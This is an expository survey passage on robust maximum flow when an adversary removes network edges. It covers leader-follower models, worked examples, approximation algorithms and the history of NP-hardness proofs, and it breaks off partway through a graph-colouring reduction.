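# Robust network flow under adversarial edge attacks: leader-follower models of routing, attack and rerouting

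## The game between administrator and adversary

Robust network flow concerns how to send goods, fuel, data or traffic through a network when some links may fail. In the adversarial version, an administrator first decides how much to send along each route. An adversary then sees this decision and removes a limited number of links, choosing those whose loss does the most damage. The administrator expects this attack and wants a routing that will still deliver as much as possible.

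Oil pipelines are the usual motivating case. *An Iterative Security Game for Computing Robust and Adaptive Network Flows* (Ghosh and Jaillet, 2019) describes a crude-oil network that connects production sites to consumers through pump stations. If someone bombs a segment during a war, the operator must reroute the oil because there is no time to rebuild. The paper also mentions supply chains, where an attack or a natural disaster can close the roads and railways between hubs. An operator can respond to such threats by sending crews to restore damaged links afterwards, or by arranging the flow beforehand so that much of it still gets through after even the worst attack. Robust flow models take the second approach.

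The mathematics of network flow had a military origin. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) recounts how T. E. Harris and Frank Ross, a retired general, modelled the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in a secret 1955 report for the US Air Force. Their network had 44 nodes and 105 links. They found a way to move 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to its satellites, and a set of links, labelled "the bottleneck", with a total capacity of exactly that amount. Harris and Ross were interested in the bottleneck because they wanted to know where to cut the network. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, who learned of the problem from Harris, became known for their work on the opposite question of how much the railways could carry.

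### Flows and cuts

A flow network consists of nodes connected by directed edges, often called arcs. Each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry. Flow starts at a source node s and ends at a sink node t. An edge flow assigns a non-negative amount to every edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node other than s and t, the amount coming in equals the amount going out. The second condition is called conservation. The value of the flow is the net amount that leaves s, which equals the net amount that reaches t.

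The running example from here on is a small network with a source s, a middle node v and a sink t. Three edges, A1, A2 and A3, lead from s to v, with capacity 2 each. Two edges, B1 and B2, lead from v to t, with capacity 6 each. The adversary can remove one edge. Without an attack, the administrator can deliver at most 6 units, the total capacity of the A edges. This maximum is the network's nominal value.

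A cut divides the nodes into two groups, with s in one and t in the other. Its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that lead from the group of s to the group of t. The running example has two cuts, the A edges with capacity 6 and the B edges with capacity 12. Everything that travels from s to t has to cross every cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved this in 1954, and Peter Elias, Amiel Feinstein and Claude Shannon proved it independently in 1956. Harris and Ross had found their flow of 163,000 tons by a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee a maximum, but the bottleneck of the same capacity proves that no larger flow is possible.

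Erickson's textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* gives Ford and Fulkerson's short argument. For any flow, we can draw a second network of possible changes to it. Each edge with room left gets an edge in the same direction, and each edge carrying flow gets one in the reverse direction, since the administrator could cancel that flow. If this second network has a path from s to t, pushing flow along the path raises the total, so the flow was not a maximum. If it has no such path, the nodes that s can still reach form a group. Every original edge leaving this group must be full, and every edge entering it must be empty, or the group would be larger. The flow therefore equals the capacity of the cut around the group, and since no flow can exceed any cut, it is a maximum. In the running example, if each A edge carries 2 units, nothing more can leave s, so the group is s alone and the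 cut around it has capacity 6.

The A edges limit how much flow the administrator can send, since the B edges have twice the capacity they need. The adversary is limited by the number of edges it can remove, so the B edges are the weak point against an attack. Removing the two B edges stops all flow, while stopping it at the A edges takes three removals. Most of what follows comes from this mismatch between capacity and the number of edges.

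### From edges to routes

An administrator can also describe a flow as a path flow, which assigns an amount to each route from s to t. The running example has six routes, since each A edge can pair with each B edge. The amount on an edge is the sum of the amounts on the routes that use it, so every path flow determines one edge flow.

The reverse step always works too, as Erickson's chapter shows. Find a route on which every edge carries something, subtract as much as the route allows, and repeat. Each subtraction empties at least one edge, so the process ends after at most as many steps as there are edges. (Some of the flow may turn out to run in circles, in which case it delivers nothing and the administrator can drop it.) But the result is usually not unique. Suppose every A edge carries 2 and every B edge carries 3. Here are two path flows that produce those same amounts:

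| Route | Even split | Sorted split |
|---|---|---|
| A1 then B1 | 1 | 2 |
| A1 then B2 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 then B1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 then B2 | 1 | 2 |
| A3 then B1 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 then B2 | 1 | 1 |

If the adversary removes a single edge and the flow on it is lost, the loss is whatever that edge carried, regardless of the split. With two removals, the split can matter. If the adversary removes A1 and B1, which carry 2 and 3 units, any unit that was going to cross both counts only once. The loss is therefore 4 under the even split, where 1 unit crosses both edges, and 3 under the sorted split, where 2 units do. *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* (Matuschke, 2025) defines the problem on path flows for this reason, since the amounts on the edges no longer determine the damage once several edges fail. (In a network this small, an adversary with two removals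 would take both B edges, so the distinction only starts to matter in larger ones.) *Rerouting flows when links fail* (Matuschke, McCormick and Oriolo, 2017) lists the ordinary maximum flow problem among the questions for which the split is irrelevant.

### Leader and follower

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before responding. The administrator is the leader and the adversary is the follower. Some authors call the administrator a planner, operator, defender or flow player, and the adversary an attacker or interdictor. The adversary has an attack budget k, the largest number of edges it can remove. Many authors write Γ for k. Ghosh and Jaillet justify a fixed budget with the example of tampering with road sensors that monitor vehicles. The attacker has to be physically nearby, so the number of people available limits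 the number of sensors attacked. Some authors let the adversary remove at most k edges and others exactly k, but the two rules are equivalent because removing one more edge never helps the administrator.

Given a flow, the adversary's best response is the attack that leaves the least. Suppose that interrupted flow is simply lost. Disser and Matuschke (2017), in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, then write the worst-case value of a path flow as:

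> total flow − the largest amount that any set of k edges can interrupt

A route is interrupted if it uses at least one removed edge. The administrator first chooses a path flow, and the adversary then chooses the attack that minimises how much of it arrives. The administrator therefore looks for the path flow that maximises this minimum.

The table shows how much flow arrives in the running example under two routings, one that sends all 6 units through B1 and one that sends 3 units through each B edge.

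| Edge removed | All 6 through B1 | 3 through each B edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| A1, A2 or A3 | 4 | 4 |
| B1 | 0 | 3 |
| B2 | 6 | 3 |
| **Worst case** | **0** | **3** |

Both routings reach the nominal value, so an administrator who ignored attacks would have no reason to prefer either. Nor would random breakdowns give a reason. If one of the five edges failed, each with equal probability, both routings would deliver 3.6 units on average, because every unit crosses exactly two edges. The routings differ when an informed adversary chooses the edge after seeing the flow. Against the first routing, the adversary always removes B1, so the outcome in the row where B2 fails and all 6 units arrive never occurs. An uneven split has a milder version of the same problem. With 4 units on B1 and 2 on B2, the adversary removes B1 and only 2 units arrive.

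Judging a flow by its minimum delivery under attack is right here because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Each unit that the adversary stops is a unit that the administrator fails to deliver, and in the basic model neither side cares about anything else. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) treats the problem as a two-person zero-sum game in which the administrator maximises the amount that gets through and the adversary minimises it. If the adversary wanted something different, such as to hurt one particular customer or to steal fuel, its best attack might not minimise total delivery. The worst-case value would then be too pessimistic as a forecast, though still valid as a guarantee.

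Because the game is zero-sum, the administrator's result also doesn't depend on how the adversary breaks ties. When each B edge carries 3 units, removing B1 and removing B2 are equally good for the adversary, and either leaves 3 units. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) similarly notes that in a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker in another setting, every best response gives the same payoff, so the value of the game is unambiguous. When the players' interests partly overlap, the follower's choice among equally good responses can change the leader's result.

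Costs need not complicate this picture much. Ghosh and Jaillet charge the administrator for every unit sent over an edge, but their adversary tries to minimise the administrator's net result, so the game stays zero-sum. In *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (Dahan and Amin, 2015), the defender pays for transport and the attacker pays for each disruption. This game is not zero-sum, but it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

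### Where the models part ways

In ordinary robust optimisation, a plan must remain feasible whatever happens. *Robustifying networks for flow problems against edge failure* (2025) points out that any edge carrying flow might fail, so no flow that delivers anything can meet this requirement. The paper therefore adds capacity to critical edges. Most other authors leave the network unchanged and use various rules for what happens to flow that reaches a missing edge.

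Under the harshest rule, interrupted flow is lost and nobody may change the remaining flow. The maximum robust flow is the path flow with the highest worst-case value under this rule. *Robust static and dynamic maximum flows* (2022) describes a version defined on edges as quite restrictive. This version weakens flow conservation, so that under every possible attack, each node may lose flow but may not send out more than it receives. It is restrictive, but its best solution is quick to compute for any budget.

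Other models permit rerouting but differ on how much an edge may carry after the attack. If the adversary removes B1 from the earlier routing with 3 units on each B edge, 3 units are stuck at v, and B2 has room for exactly 3 more. The adaptive model, which Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Stiller (2013) introduced in *Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, doesn't allow B2 to take them. The administrator can rearrange the flow everywhere after the attack, but no edge may carry more than it did before. Ridremont, Watel, Poirion and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Network Flow with k-Arc Destruction*, trace the adjustable flow to pipelines, whose operators can plausibly redirect oil after a failure. The limit makes sense if the operator built each pipe for its planned load. Ghosh and Jaillet let edges downstream of the attack fill to capacity, so B2 can take the 3 stranded units. They argue that liquid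 under pressure would push into the neighbouring pipes anyway.

Matuschke and colleagues have communication networks in mind and impose different restrictions. When a link fails, only the traffic that was using it may be rerouted, because interrupting other customers is undesirable and rearranging a whole network safely is difficult. The new route must start at the node where the traffic got stuck. All of the interrupted flow must still reach the sink, so the administrator has to reserve enough capacity in advance. The aim is to find the largest flow that no single failure can reduce.

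The order of moves can also change. In network interdiction, the adversary removes edges first, and the administrator then routes the best flow through what remains. *Discounted Cuts* (Drange, Fomin and colleagues, 2025) uses "Stackelberg" for this reversed order, so the term does not always mean that the administrator leads. In Dahan and Amin's game, the two sides act simultaneously.

The basic model specifies what each side knows as well as who moves first. Both know the network and its capacities, the administrator knows the budget k, and the adversary sees the exact flow. Ghosh and Jaillet adopt this strong adversary deliberately. They contrast it with the planning of security patrols, where attacker and defender act at the same time and the defender can gain from a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among several plans. The assumption is cautious, since few real saboteurs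 will know the load on every pipe. The worst-case value is therefore a lower bound on delivery against any adversary with the same budget and less information.

### Hard problems and approximate answers

The running example is small enough to solve by hand, but for large networks, several of these models lead to NP-hard problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, so they look for methods that are slow on some inputs or whose solutions may not be optimal.

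An approximation factor limits how far an algorithm's solution can fall short of the best one. For a maximisation problem, an algorithm with factor 2 always finds a solution worth at least half of the best. Matuschke and colleagues, for instance, prove that finding the largest flow that survives any single failure under their rerouting rule is NP-hard, and then give a fast algorithm with factor 2. The factor is a worst-case guarantee, so the solution for a given network may be much closer to the best.

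## Choosing a flow that cannot be changed after the attack

When interrupted flow is lost and nobody can reroute the rest, the administrator looks for the maximum robust flow. This is a linear program: the objective and the constraints are sums of variables with fixed weights. Disser and Matuschke use one variable x_P for the amount on each route P and one more variable, λ, for the loss:

> maximise (sum of x_P over all routes P) − λ
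>
> for every edge e: sum of x_P over the routes that use e ≤ capacity of e
>
> for every set S of k edges: sum of x_P over the routes that use at least one edge of S ≤ λ
>
> for every route P: x_P ≥ 0

The first family of constraints keeps each edge within its capacity. The second has one constraint for each possible attack, with the flow that the attack interrupts on its left side, so λ must be at least the worst loss. Because the objective subtracts λ, an optimal solution sets λ equal to the worst loss, and the objective then equals the worst-case value. The last family rules out negative amounts.

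For the running example, the program has six route variables and λ, five capacity constraints and five attack constraints. Its size becomes a problem on larger networks. A chain of 30 stages with two parallel edges at each stage has only 60 edges but more than a billion routes. The same chain has 1,770 possible attacks when k = 2 and about 5.5 million when k = 5.

An edge flow would need far fewer variables, but when several edges are removed, the worst-case value can depend on how the flow is split into routes. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (Mies, Peis and Wierz, 2018) shows a small network in which the worst-case value is 1 under one split and 0 under another.

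### One removal

The difficulty disappears when k = 1. Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair, who first posed the problem, solved this case in *Maximizing residual flow under an arc destruction* (2001). With a single removal, the worst loss is the largest flow on any edge. The attack constraint for an edge e is then "flow on e ≤ λ", which has the same form as a capacity constraint. Neither kind of constraint now depends on the routes, so the administrator can work with an edge flow, add the conservation constraints, and split the answer into routes in any way at the end.

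For a fixed λ, what remains is an ordinary maximum flow problem in which every edge has a capacity of λ or its own capacity, whichever is smaller. The best λ is the one that maximises the flow minus λ. Here is the running example for several caps:

| Cap λ | Most that the A edges can carry | Most that the B edges can carry | Maximum flow | Flow − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
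| **3** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **3** |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Up to λ = 3, raising the cap by 1 lets one more unit through each of the two B edges, so the flow grows by 2 while the possible loss grows by 1. Beyond 3, the A edges are full and a higher cap only allows a more uneven flow. The best value is therefore 6 − 3 = 3, which proves that the routing with 3 units on each B edge is optimal.

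This flow also delivers the nominal value of 6. For k = 1, some flow always maximises both the nominal and the worst-case value. Suppose the cap λ on each edge is low enough to hold the flow below the nominal value. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the capped flow fills some cut. The cap must reduce the capacity of at least one edge in that cut, since otherwise the cut would have the same capacity in the original network and the nominal value could not be higher. If λ rises slightly, the capacity of every such cut therefore rises at least as fast, and so does the flow, which means that flow minus λ cannot fall. The administrator can keep raising λ without loss until the flow reaches the nominal value. The maximum robust flow for k = 1 is therefore a maximum flow whose busiest edge carries as little as possible.

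Some goods travel only in whole units, such as full tank wagons. If A3 had a capacity of 1, the nominal value would be 5 and the best flow would put 2.5 on each B edge, so 2.5 would survive the attack. In whole units, the administrator can guarantee only 2. The method still works, because the administrator only needs to try the whole-number caps on either side of the best fractional cap. Here, those caps are 2 and 3, and both guarantee 2.

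### Several removals

Once the adversary can remove two edges, the administrator may have to give up nominal flow. The running example can't show this, since removing B1 and B2 stops every flow. Consider instead a network with two middle nodes, p and q:

| Edges | Capacity of each | Maximum flow | Cautious flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from s to p | 1 | 1 on each | 1 on each |
| One from s to q | 2 | 2 | 1 |
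| One from p to q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One from p to t | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two from q to t | 1 | 1 on each | 1 on each |
| **Delivered before the attack** | | **4** | **3** |
| **Delivered after the worst two removals** | | **0** | **1** |

Only one flow delivers 4 units, and it sends 2 through the edge from s to q and 2 through the edge from p to t. An adversary who removes those two edges stops the whole flow. The cautious flow puts 1 unit on each of the seven edges, so two removals interrupt at most 2 of its 3 units, leaving at least 1. No flow can guarantee more than 1, because after the same two removals all remaining flow has to cross the edge from p to q. The argument for k = 1 fails here because the fourth unit of flow raises the load on two edges, and the adversary can remove both.

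In this network, the nominal value is 4/3 of what the robust flow delivers when there is no attack. *Robust static and dynamic maximum flows* calls this ratio the "price of robustness". For every k of at least 2 and any fraction between 1 and 2k/(k+1), the paper constructs a network with that ratio. It leaves open whether the ratio has an upper limit.

When all edges have the same capacity, the cut with the least capacity is also the cut with the fewest edges, so the mismatch in the running example cannot occur. Disser and Matuschke prove that any maximum flow is then also a maximum robust flow, whatever the budget k. Suppose every capacity is 1 and the smallest cut has c edges. If c ≤ k, the adversary can remove the whole cut, so every flow has a worst-case value of 0. If c > k, the adversary can remove k edges of the cut, so no flow can guarantee more than c − k units. A maximum flow delivers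 c units and no edge carries more than 1 of them, so removing k edges interrupts at most k units and at least c − k arrive, which matches the upper bound.

The problem is NP-hard for k ≥ 2 when capacities are unequal. For a large network, an administrator can either change the model or accept a flow that is provably close to optimal.

### Guarantees node by node

Bertsimas and colleagues took the first course in *Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*. Their robust model is the edge version with weakened conservation, in which each middle node has to be able to honour its outflow after any k failures:

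> flow into the node − flow on its k busiest incoming edges ≥ flow out of the node

The objective applies the same rule at the sink: total inflow minus the k busiest incoming edges.

This model can be solved in polynomial time for every k because it works with nodes and edges, which are few compared with routes. Listing every set of k incoming edges at a node would still take a lot of computation, but a threshold μ makes the list unnecessary. The total flow on the k incoming edges that carry the most is at most k times μ plus the sum of the amounts by which individual edges exceed μ. The two are equal when μ is the kth largest flow on an incoming edge. The model therefore needs only one threshold per node and one excess variable per edge in place of the list.

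In the running example, the A edges bring 6 units to v. If one fails, 4 remain, so v may send out only 4. Splitting these evenly puts 2 on each B edge, and if one of those fails, 2 units reach t. The edge model guarantees these 2 units, compared with 3 in the path model. The edge model subtracts a failed A edge at v and then a failed B edge at t, although the adversary can remove only one edge in total. In a network with many layers, it applies the adversary's full budget again at every layer.

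In the edge model, a node with k or fewer incoming edges cannot send out any flow, since the adversary could cut off its whole supply. Suppose a network consists of k + 1 separate routes from s to t, each with its own middle node and two edges of capacity 1. The path model guarantees 1 unit, because the adversary can break only k of the routes, but the edge model allows no flow, since each middle node has only one incoming edge. *Robust static and dynamic maximum flows* points out that there is no bound on how far the edge model's guarantee can fall below the path model's.

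The edge model can also guarantee more than the path model. In the reverse of the running example, two edges of capacity 6 lead from s to v and three edges of capacity 2 lead from v to t. The path model still guarantees 3, since reversing every route leaves the losses unchanged. In the edge model, s can send 12 units to v. If one large edge fails, 6 units still arrive at v, enough to fill all three outgoing edges. If an outgoing edge fails instead, 2 units are lost, so the guarantee is 4.

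The gain comes from oversupply. Before any attack, half of the flow that reaches v cannot be sent onward, and the objective doesn't count this waste. That may be acceptable for water behind a dam or duplicate data packets, but it makes less sense for crude oil, which someone has to store or pay for.

### Partial routes

Christian Biefel and co-authors combined the two models in *Robust static and dynamic maximum flows*. They assign flow to subpaths, which are parts of a route that can start and end at any node. If an edge fails, all flow on the subpaths through it is lost. Whichever k edges fail, the surviving flow on subpaths that end at a middle node must be at least as large as the total flow assigned to subpaths that start there. The path model allows only complete routes and the edge model only single edges. The subpath model allows both, so its best value is at least as high as either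 of theirs.

Comparing the three models with k = 1 shows how they differ:

| Network | Edge model | Path model | Subpath model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Running example reversed | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Two separate routes with capacity 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two edges of capacity 2 from s to v, three of capacity 1 from v to t | 4/3 | 3/2 | 2 |

In the last network, mixing the two kinds of flow works better than using either kind alone. The administrator sends 1/3 of a unit along each of the six complete routes, which uses half of each edge from s to v. The other half of each edge carries 1 unit that stops at v. If an attack removes one of these two units, the other still arrives, so 1 new unit can safely start at v and spread over the three outgoing edges, filling them. Then 3 units reach t, and removing any single edge loses at most 1 of them. In the path model, the 3 units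 must be divided between the two edges from s to v, so half can be lost, while in the edge model only 2 units can leave v.

For k = 1, the subpath model remains solvable in polynomial time, and one of its optimal flows also reaches the nominal value. When k can be arbitrarily large, the problem is NP-hard, like the path model.

For k = 1 in networks without directed cycles, Biefel and co-authors prove that the subpath value is at most twice the path value. They start from the best subpath flow and extend each partial route that ends at t backwards, in proportion to the flow arriving at its starting node. Because the arriving flow has to cover the departing flow after any one failure, they can arrange for any one edge to supply at most half of the departing flow. At most half of the extended flow then uses the same edge, which limits the loss from converting partial routes into full paths.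 The factor 2 cannot be improved. With two large edges from s to v and η edges of capacity 1 from v to t, the subpath value is η − 1 and the path value is η/2, so the ratio approaches 2 as η grows.

For larger budgets, similar networks have ratios close to k + 1. The paper conjectures that no network exceeds this, but its proof relies on identifying the worst single edge and does not extend to larger budgets.

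### Spreading the flow over disjoint routes

An administrator who needs complete routes and faces several removals can still find a good flow quickly by using multiroute flows, which Charu Aggarwal and James Orlin studied in 2002. A (k+1)-route flow consists of bundles, each with k + 1 routes that share no edge and carry equal amounts. Removing one edge breaks at most one route in a bundle, so at least one route in every bundle survives k removals, and at least 1/(k+1) of the flow arrives. A maximum (k+1)-route flow can be computed in polynomial time, and *A (k + 1)-Approximation Robust Network Flow Algorithm* (Baffier and Suppakitpaisarn, 2014) uses it to approximate the maximum robust flow within a factor of k + 1.

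The factor requires the total amount in the bundles to be at least R, the best possible worst-case value. A short argument with cuts shows that it is. Cap every edge at R/(k+1) and look at any cut:

- If more than k of its edges have at least this capacity, those edges alone can carry R.
- If at most k edges do, the adversary could remove all of them. Some flow still delivers R after that attack, so the other edges of the cut must have a total capacity of at least R, and the cap doesn't affect them.

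Every cut in the capped network still has capacity at least R, so by the max-flow min-cut theorem the network has a flow of value R. No edge carries more than R/(k+1) of this flow, and any such flow can be split into bundles of k + 1 disjoint routes. The maximum (k+1)-route flow therefore has value at least R, and at least R/(k+1) of it survives the attack.

In the running example, the method finds the best routing, because a 2-route flow can deliver 6 units only if each B edge carries 3. But the definition only limits each edge to its share of the flow and does not require the flow to be spread any further. Suppose twelve edges of capacity 1 lead from s to v, twelve edges of capacity 12 lead from v to t, and k = 1. Sending 6 units through each of two edges into t is a maximum 2-route flow, with a worst-case value of 6. Using all twelve equally would guarantee 11. As the number of edges on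 both sides grows, the best worst-case value approaches twice what the method may return.

### Capping every edge

The other method extends the solution for k = 1. If no edge carries more than λ, then k removals interrupt at most kλ, whatever the routes. The administrator caps every edge at λ and maximises

> flow − kλ

over both the flow and λ. This is a small linear program on edge amounts, and any split of its solution into routes has at least the computed worst-case value. In the network with twelve exits, it sets λ = 1 and finds the guarantee of 11.

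The capped program also comes from *Robust and Adaptive Network Flows*, where its guarantee depended on the share of flow that the best solution loses. In *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, Bertsimas and colleagues replaced this with a factor that depends only on k:

> 1 + ⌊k/2⌋ × ⌈k/2⌉ / (k + 1)

The brackets mean that k/2 is rounded down and up. The factor is well below that of multiroute flows:

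| Budget k | Capped program | Multiroute flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9/5 | 5 |
| 10 | about 3.3 | 11 |

For k = 2, the capped program thus guarantees at least three quarters of the best worst-case value. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that if the best capped flow is a maximum flow of the original network, no other flow has a higher worst-case value, so the administrator can sometimes confirm afterwards that the solution is exact.

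The program falls short when the busiest edges lie on the same routes, because kλ then counts some of the loss twice. The factor for k = 2 is tight in a network with six edges of capacity 1 and one edge of capacity 6 from s to v, followed by three edges of unlimited capacity from v to t. The best administrator sends all 12 units, puts 4 on each exit, and divides the flow from the large edge equally among the exits. These are the adversary's main options:

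| Edges removed | Flow on those edges | Counted twice | Lost | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 4 + 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Large edge and one exit | 6 + 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Large edge and one small edge | 6 + 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The worst-case value is 4. In the capped program, this flow would have a value of 12 − 2 × 6 = 0, because its busiest edge carries 6. The program would instead select a cap of 3, which limits the total to 9 and gives 9 − 2 × 3 = 3. The administrator would give up 3 units of nominal flow and 1 unit of guaranteed delivery to avoid a loss that the adversary cannot inflict.

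Mies and colleagues find that the capped program is exactly right against an adversary who can divide the budget and remove fractions of edges, with the damage adding up along each route. In this network, such an adversary would remove half of the large edge and half of each exit, for a total of two edges. Routes through the large edge then lose all their flow, and routes through the small edges lose half. Since the small edges carry at most 6 units, no flow can deliver more than 3. The gap between 3 and 4 arises because the program ignores that real removals are all or nothing.

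For large k, the capped program's approximation factor grows roughly as k/4. In 2025, Matuschke noted that every known approximation factor for the maximum robust flow grows linearly with k, and nobody had shown that a constant factor is impossible.

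## Why the best unchangeable flow is hard to compute

Papers have described maximum robust flow as NP-hard for k = 2 since 2007. The claim is correct, but the original proof contained an error that nobody pointed out in print for nearly ten years. The first valid proof appeared in November 2025.

Hardness proofs usually work by reduction, a fast algorithm that turns every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the known hard problem quickly too.

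### The argument of 2007

Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. The administrator's program maximises over flows, and its dual minimises over prices and probabilities. It sets a price y_e for each unit of capacity on edge e, and a probability z_S for each set S of k edges:

> minimise the sum of (capacity of e × y_e) over all edges e
>
> for every route P: sum of y_e over the edges of P + sum of z_S over the attacks S that hit P ≥ 1
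>
> sum of z_S over all attacks S = 1
>
> all y_e and z_S ≥ 0

The probabilities describe an adversary who picks an attack at random. The prices along each route must add up to at least the probability that the attack misses the route, so a route hit with probability 1/2 needs prices totaling at least 1/2. This probability is also the average share of the route's flow that survives. Adding up the surviving flow over all routes shows that the average delivery is at most the total price of the network's capacity. The worst attack leaves no more than the average, so every valid choice of prices and probabilities gives an upper limit on the worst-case value.

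In the running example, suppose the adversary removes B1 or B2 with probability 1/2 each, and each A edge has a weight of 1/2 per unit of capacity. Every route uses one A edge and one B edge, so the A edge's weight plus the probability of losing the B edge is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The total weighted capacity is 3 × 2 × 1/2 = 3, the same as the 3 units the best routing guarantees.

For a fixed k, the dual has a manageable number of variables, one for each edge and one for each attack. For the chain with 60 edges and k = 2, that makes 1,830. But the dual also has a constraint for each route, and this chain has more than a billion routes. The standard remedy is a separation algorithm, which takes proposed values for the variables and either finds a violated constraint or confirms that there is none. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved that fast separation makes fast optimisation possible without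 listing all the constraints, and that the converse also holds: fast optimisation makes fast separation possible.

Here, separation means looking for a route whose prices and probability of being hit add up to less than 1. When k = 1, every edge contributes its own price and its own probability, so the route with the smallest total is an ordinary shortest path. When k = 2, an attack on edges e and f hits a route that uses either of them, but its probability counts only once if the route uses both. Adding f therefore increases the total by less if the route already uses e. *The maximum residual flow problem* (Du and Chandrasekaran, 2007) proved that finding a route with a total below 1 is NP-hard when edges share attacks in this way. Du and Chandrasekaran concluded that maximum robust flow is also NP-hard.

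### What was wrong with it

Disser and Matuschke showed in 2017 that the conclusion does not follow. The theorem about separation concerns algorithms that can optimise any linear objective over the same set of feasible points. If separation is hard, some objectives are hard to optimise, but they need not include the ones of interest. In the dual of maximum robust flow, the objective includes every price but none of the probabilities. Objectives of this form are a small part of all possible ones, and the 2007 proof leaves open the possibility that they could all be easy.

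The robust flow problem is trivial on the networks in the 2007 proof. They contain a cut of two edges, so every flow has a worst-case value of 0. The dual solution gives probability 1 to the attack on that cut and sets every other dual variable to 0. Separation is hard in these networks even though the optimum is easy to write down. Disser and Matuschke expected a correct proof to need "considerably more involved instances".

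Some specialists knew of the problem before 2017. *Robust Flows over Time* (2016) cites a private communication from Disser and Matuschke dated 2015.

### Large budgets and whole units

To partly replace the result they had taken away, Disser and Matuschke proved that maximum robust flow is NP-hard when the budget k is part of the input and so can grow with the network. Their reduction starts from Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph, here a set of vertices with links between some of them, has c vertices that are all linked to each other.

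In this network, the adversary has just enough removals to stop all the large flows. It can stop those that belong to a given vertex in two ways. It can remove a big group of edges near the sink, but it has enough removals to do this for only c vertices. For the other vertices, it removes a few edges near the source, including two for each link of the vertex. If it has removed the groups near the sink for both ends of a link, it doesn't have to remove any edges for that link, so each link among the c chosen vertices saves two removals. With c = 3, a triangle has three links and saves 6 removals, while three vertices in a row have only two links and save 4.

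The adversary can use its saved removals on a separate part of the network, where the administrator has to choose between a slightly larger flow that loads two edges heavily and a slightly smaller one that spreads the load. The larger flow is better unless the adversary has enough removals left for those two edges as well, which happens exactly when the graph has the clique. Computing the best routing would therefore also solve the Clique problem.

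The problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that the difficulty doesn't depend on very large numbers in the input. It stays hard when every capacity is either 1 or unlimited, and even when the network has few enough routes to list them all. But the proof relies on the difficulty of finding the worst attack on a given flow. For k = 2, the administrator can find that attack by trying every pair of edges, so this approach could not settle the case that Du and Chandrasekaran had studied.

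Disser and Matuschke did prove that the problem is NP-hard for k = 2 when goods travel in whole units. They start from another NP-hard problem, which asks whether a directed graph contains a route from s₁ to t₁ and a route from s₂ to t₂ that share no edge. They embed this graph, with capacity 1 on each edge, in a slightly larger network and ask whether a whole-number flow can guarantee 3 units. After one particular attack, 3 units can arrive only if one of them travels from s₂ to t₂. After another, 3 can arrive only if the flow also contains a unit from s₁ to t₁. If suitable routes exist, the administrator can send 7 units and lose at most 4. If they don't, the best guarantee is 2 or less.

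An algorithm with an approximation factor below 3/2 could always distinguish an optimal value of 3 from one of 2, so no fast algorithm can have such a factor unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. This holds even if no capacity exceeds 3. Requiring whole units makes the problem harder to approximate, because the capped program has a factor of 4/3 for k = 2 when the administrator can divide units.

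If no capacity exceeds 2, whole-number flows are easy again for any budget. Let c be the smallest number of edges in a cut and F the nominal value. The best guarantee is then the largest of

> 0, c − k and F − 2k

Against k edge removals, the administrator can guarantee c − k units by sending at most 1 unit over each edge, or F − 2k units by using the full capacities. With c = 5 and F = 8, using the full capacities is better against two removals, guaranteeing 4 units instead of 3. Against four removals, sending at most 1 unit over each edge is better, guaranteeing 1 unit instead of 0.

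### Colouring a graph with a flow

Matuschke proved in November 2025 that maximum robust flow is NP-hard for every fixed k above 1. The proof, which does not use separation, starts from a seemingly more general version of the problem, in which the adversary may remove only certain combinations of edges. A compatibility graph shows which pairs of edges can fail together, so when k = 2, the adversary can remove a single edge or one compatible pair.

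Suppose that every edge has capacity 1 and is full, and that the administrator must never lose more than 1 unit. If different goods pass over the two edges of a compatible pair, the pair carries 2 units, which is too much. Both edges must therefore carry the same goods on the same routes, so compatibility can force routes that use one edge to use another edge much further along.

Matuschke uses this to encode fractional graph colouring. An ordinary colouring gives each vertex one colour so that linked vertices have different colours. The vertices of one colour form an independent set, a group with no links inside it. A fractional colouring gives weights to independent sets so that the weights of the sets containing any given vertex add up to 1. The fractional chromatic number is the smallest possible total weight. A ring of five vertices needs three colours, but its fractional chromatic number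 is only 2.5, because each of the five unlinked pairs can have weight 1/2 and every vertex belongs to two of them. Lund and Yannakakis proved in 1994 that deciding whether this number is at most a given whole number ℓ is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and solutions can be checked quickly.

The network is a chain with one stage for each link of the graph, and each stage has ℓ parallel edges of capacity 1. In the stage for the link between X and Y, one edge is labeled X and another is labeled Y. Two edges are compatible if they have the same label. The administrator must send ℓ units and lose at most 1.

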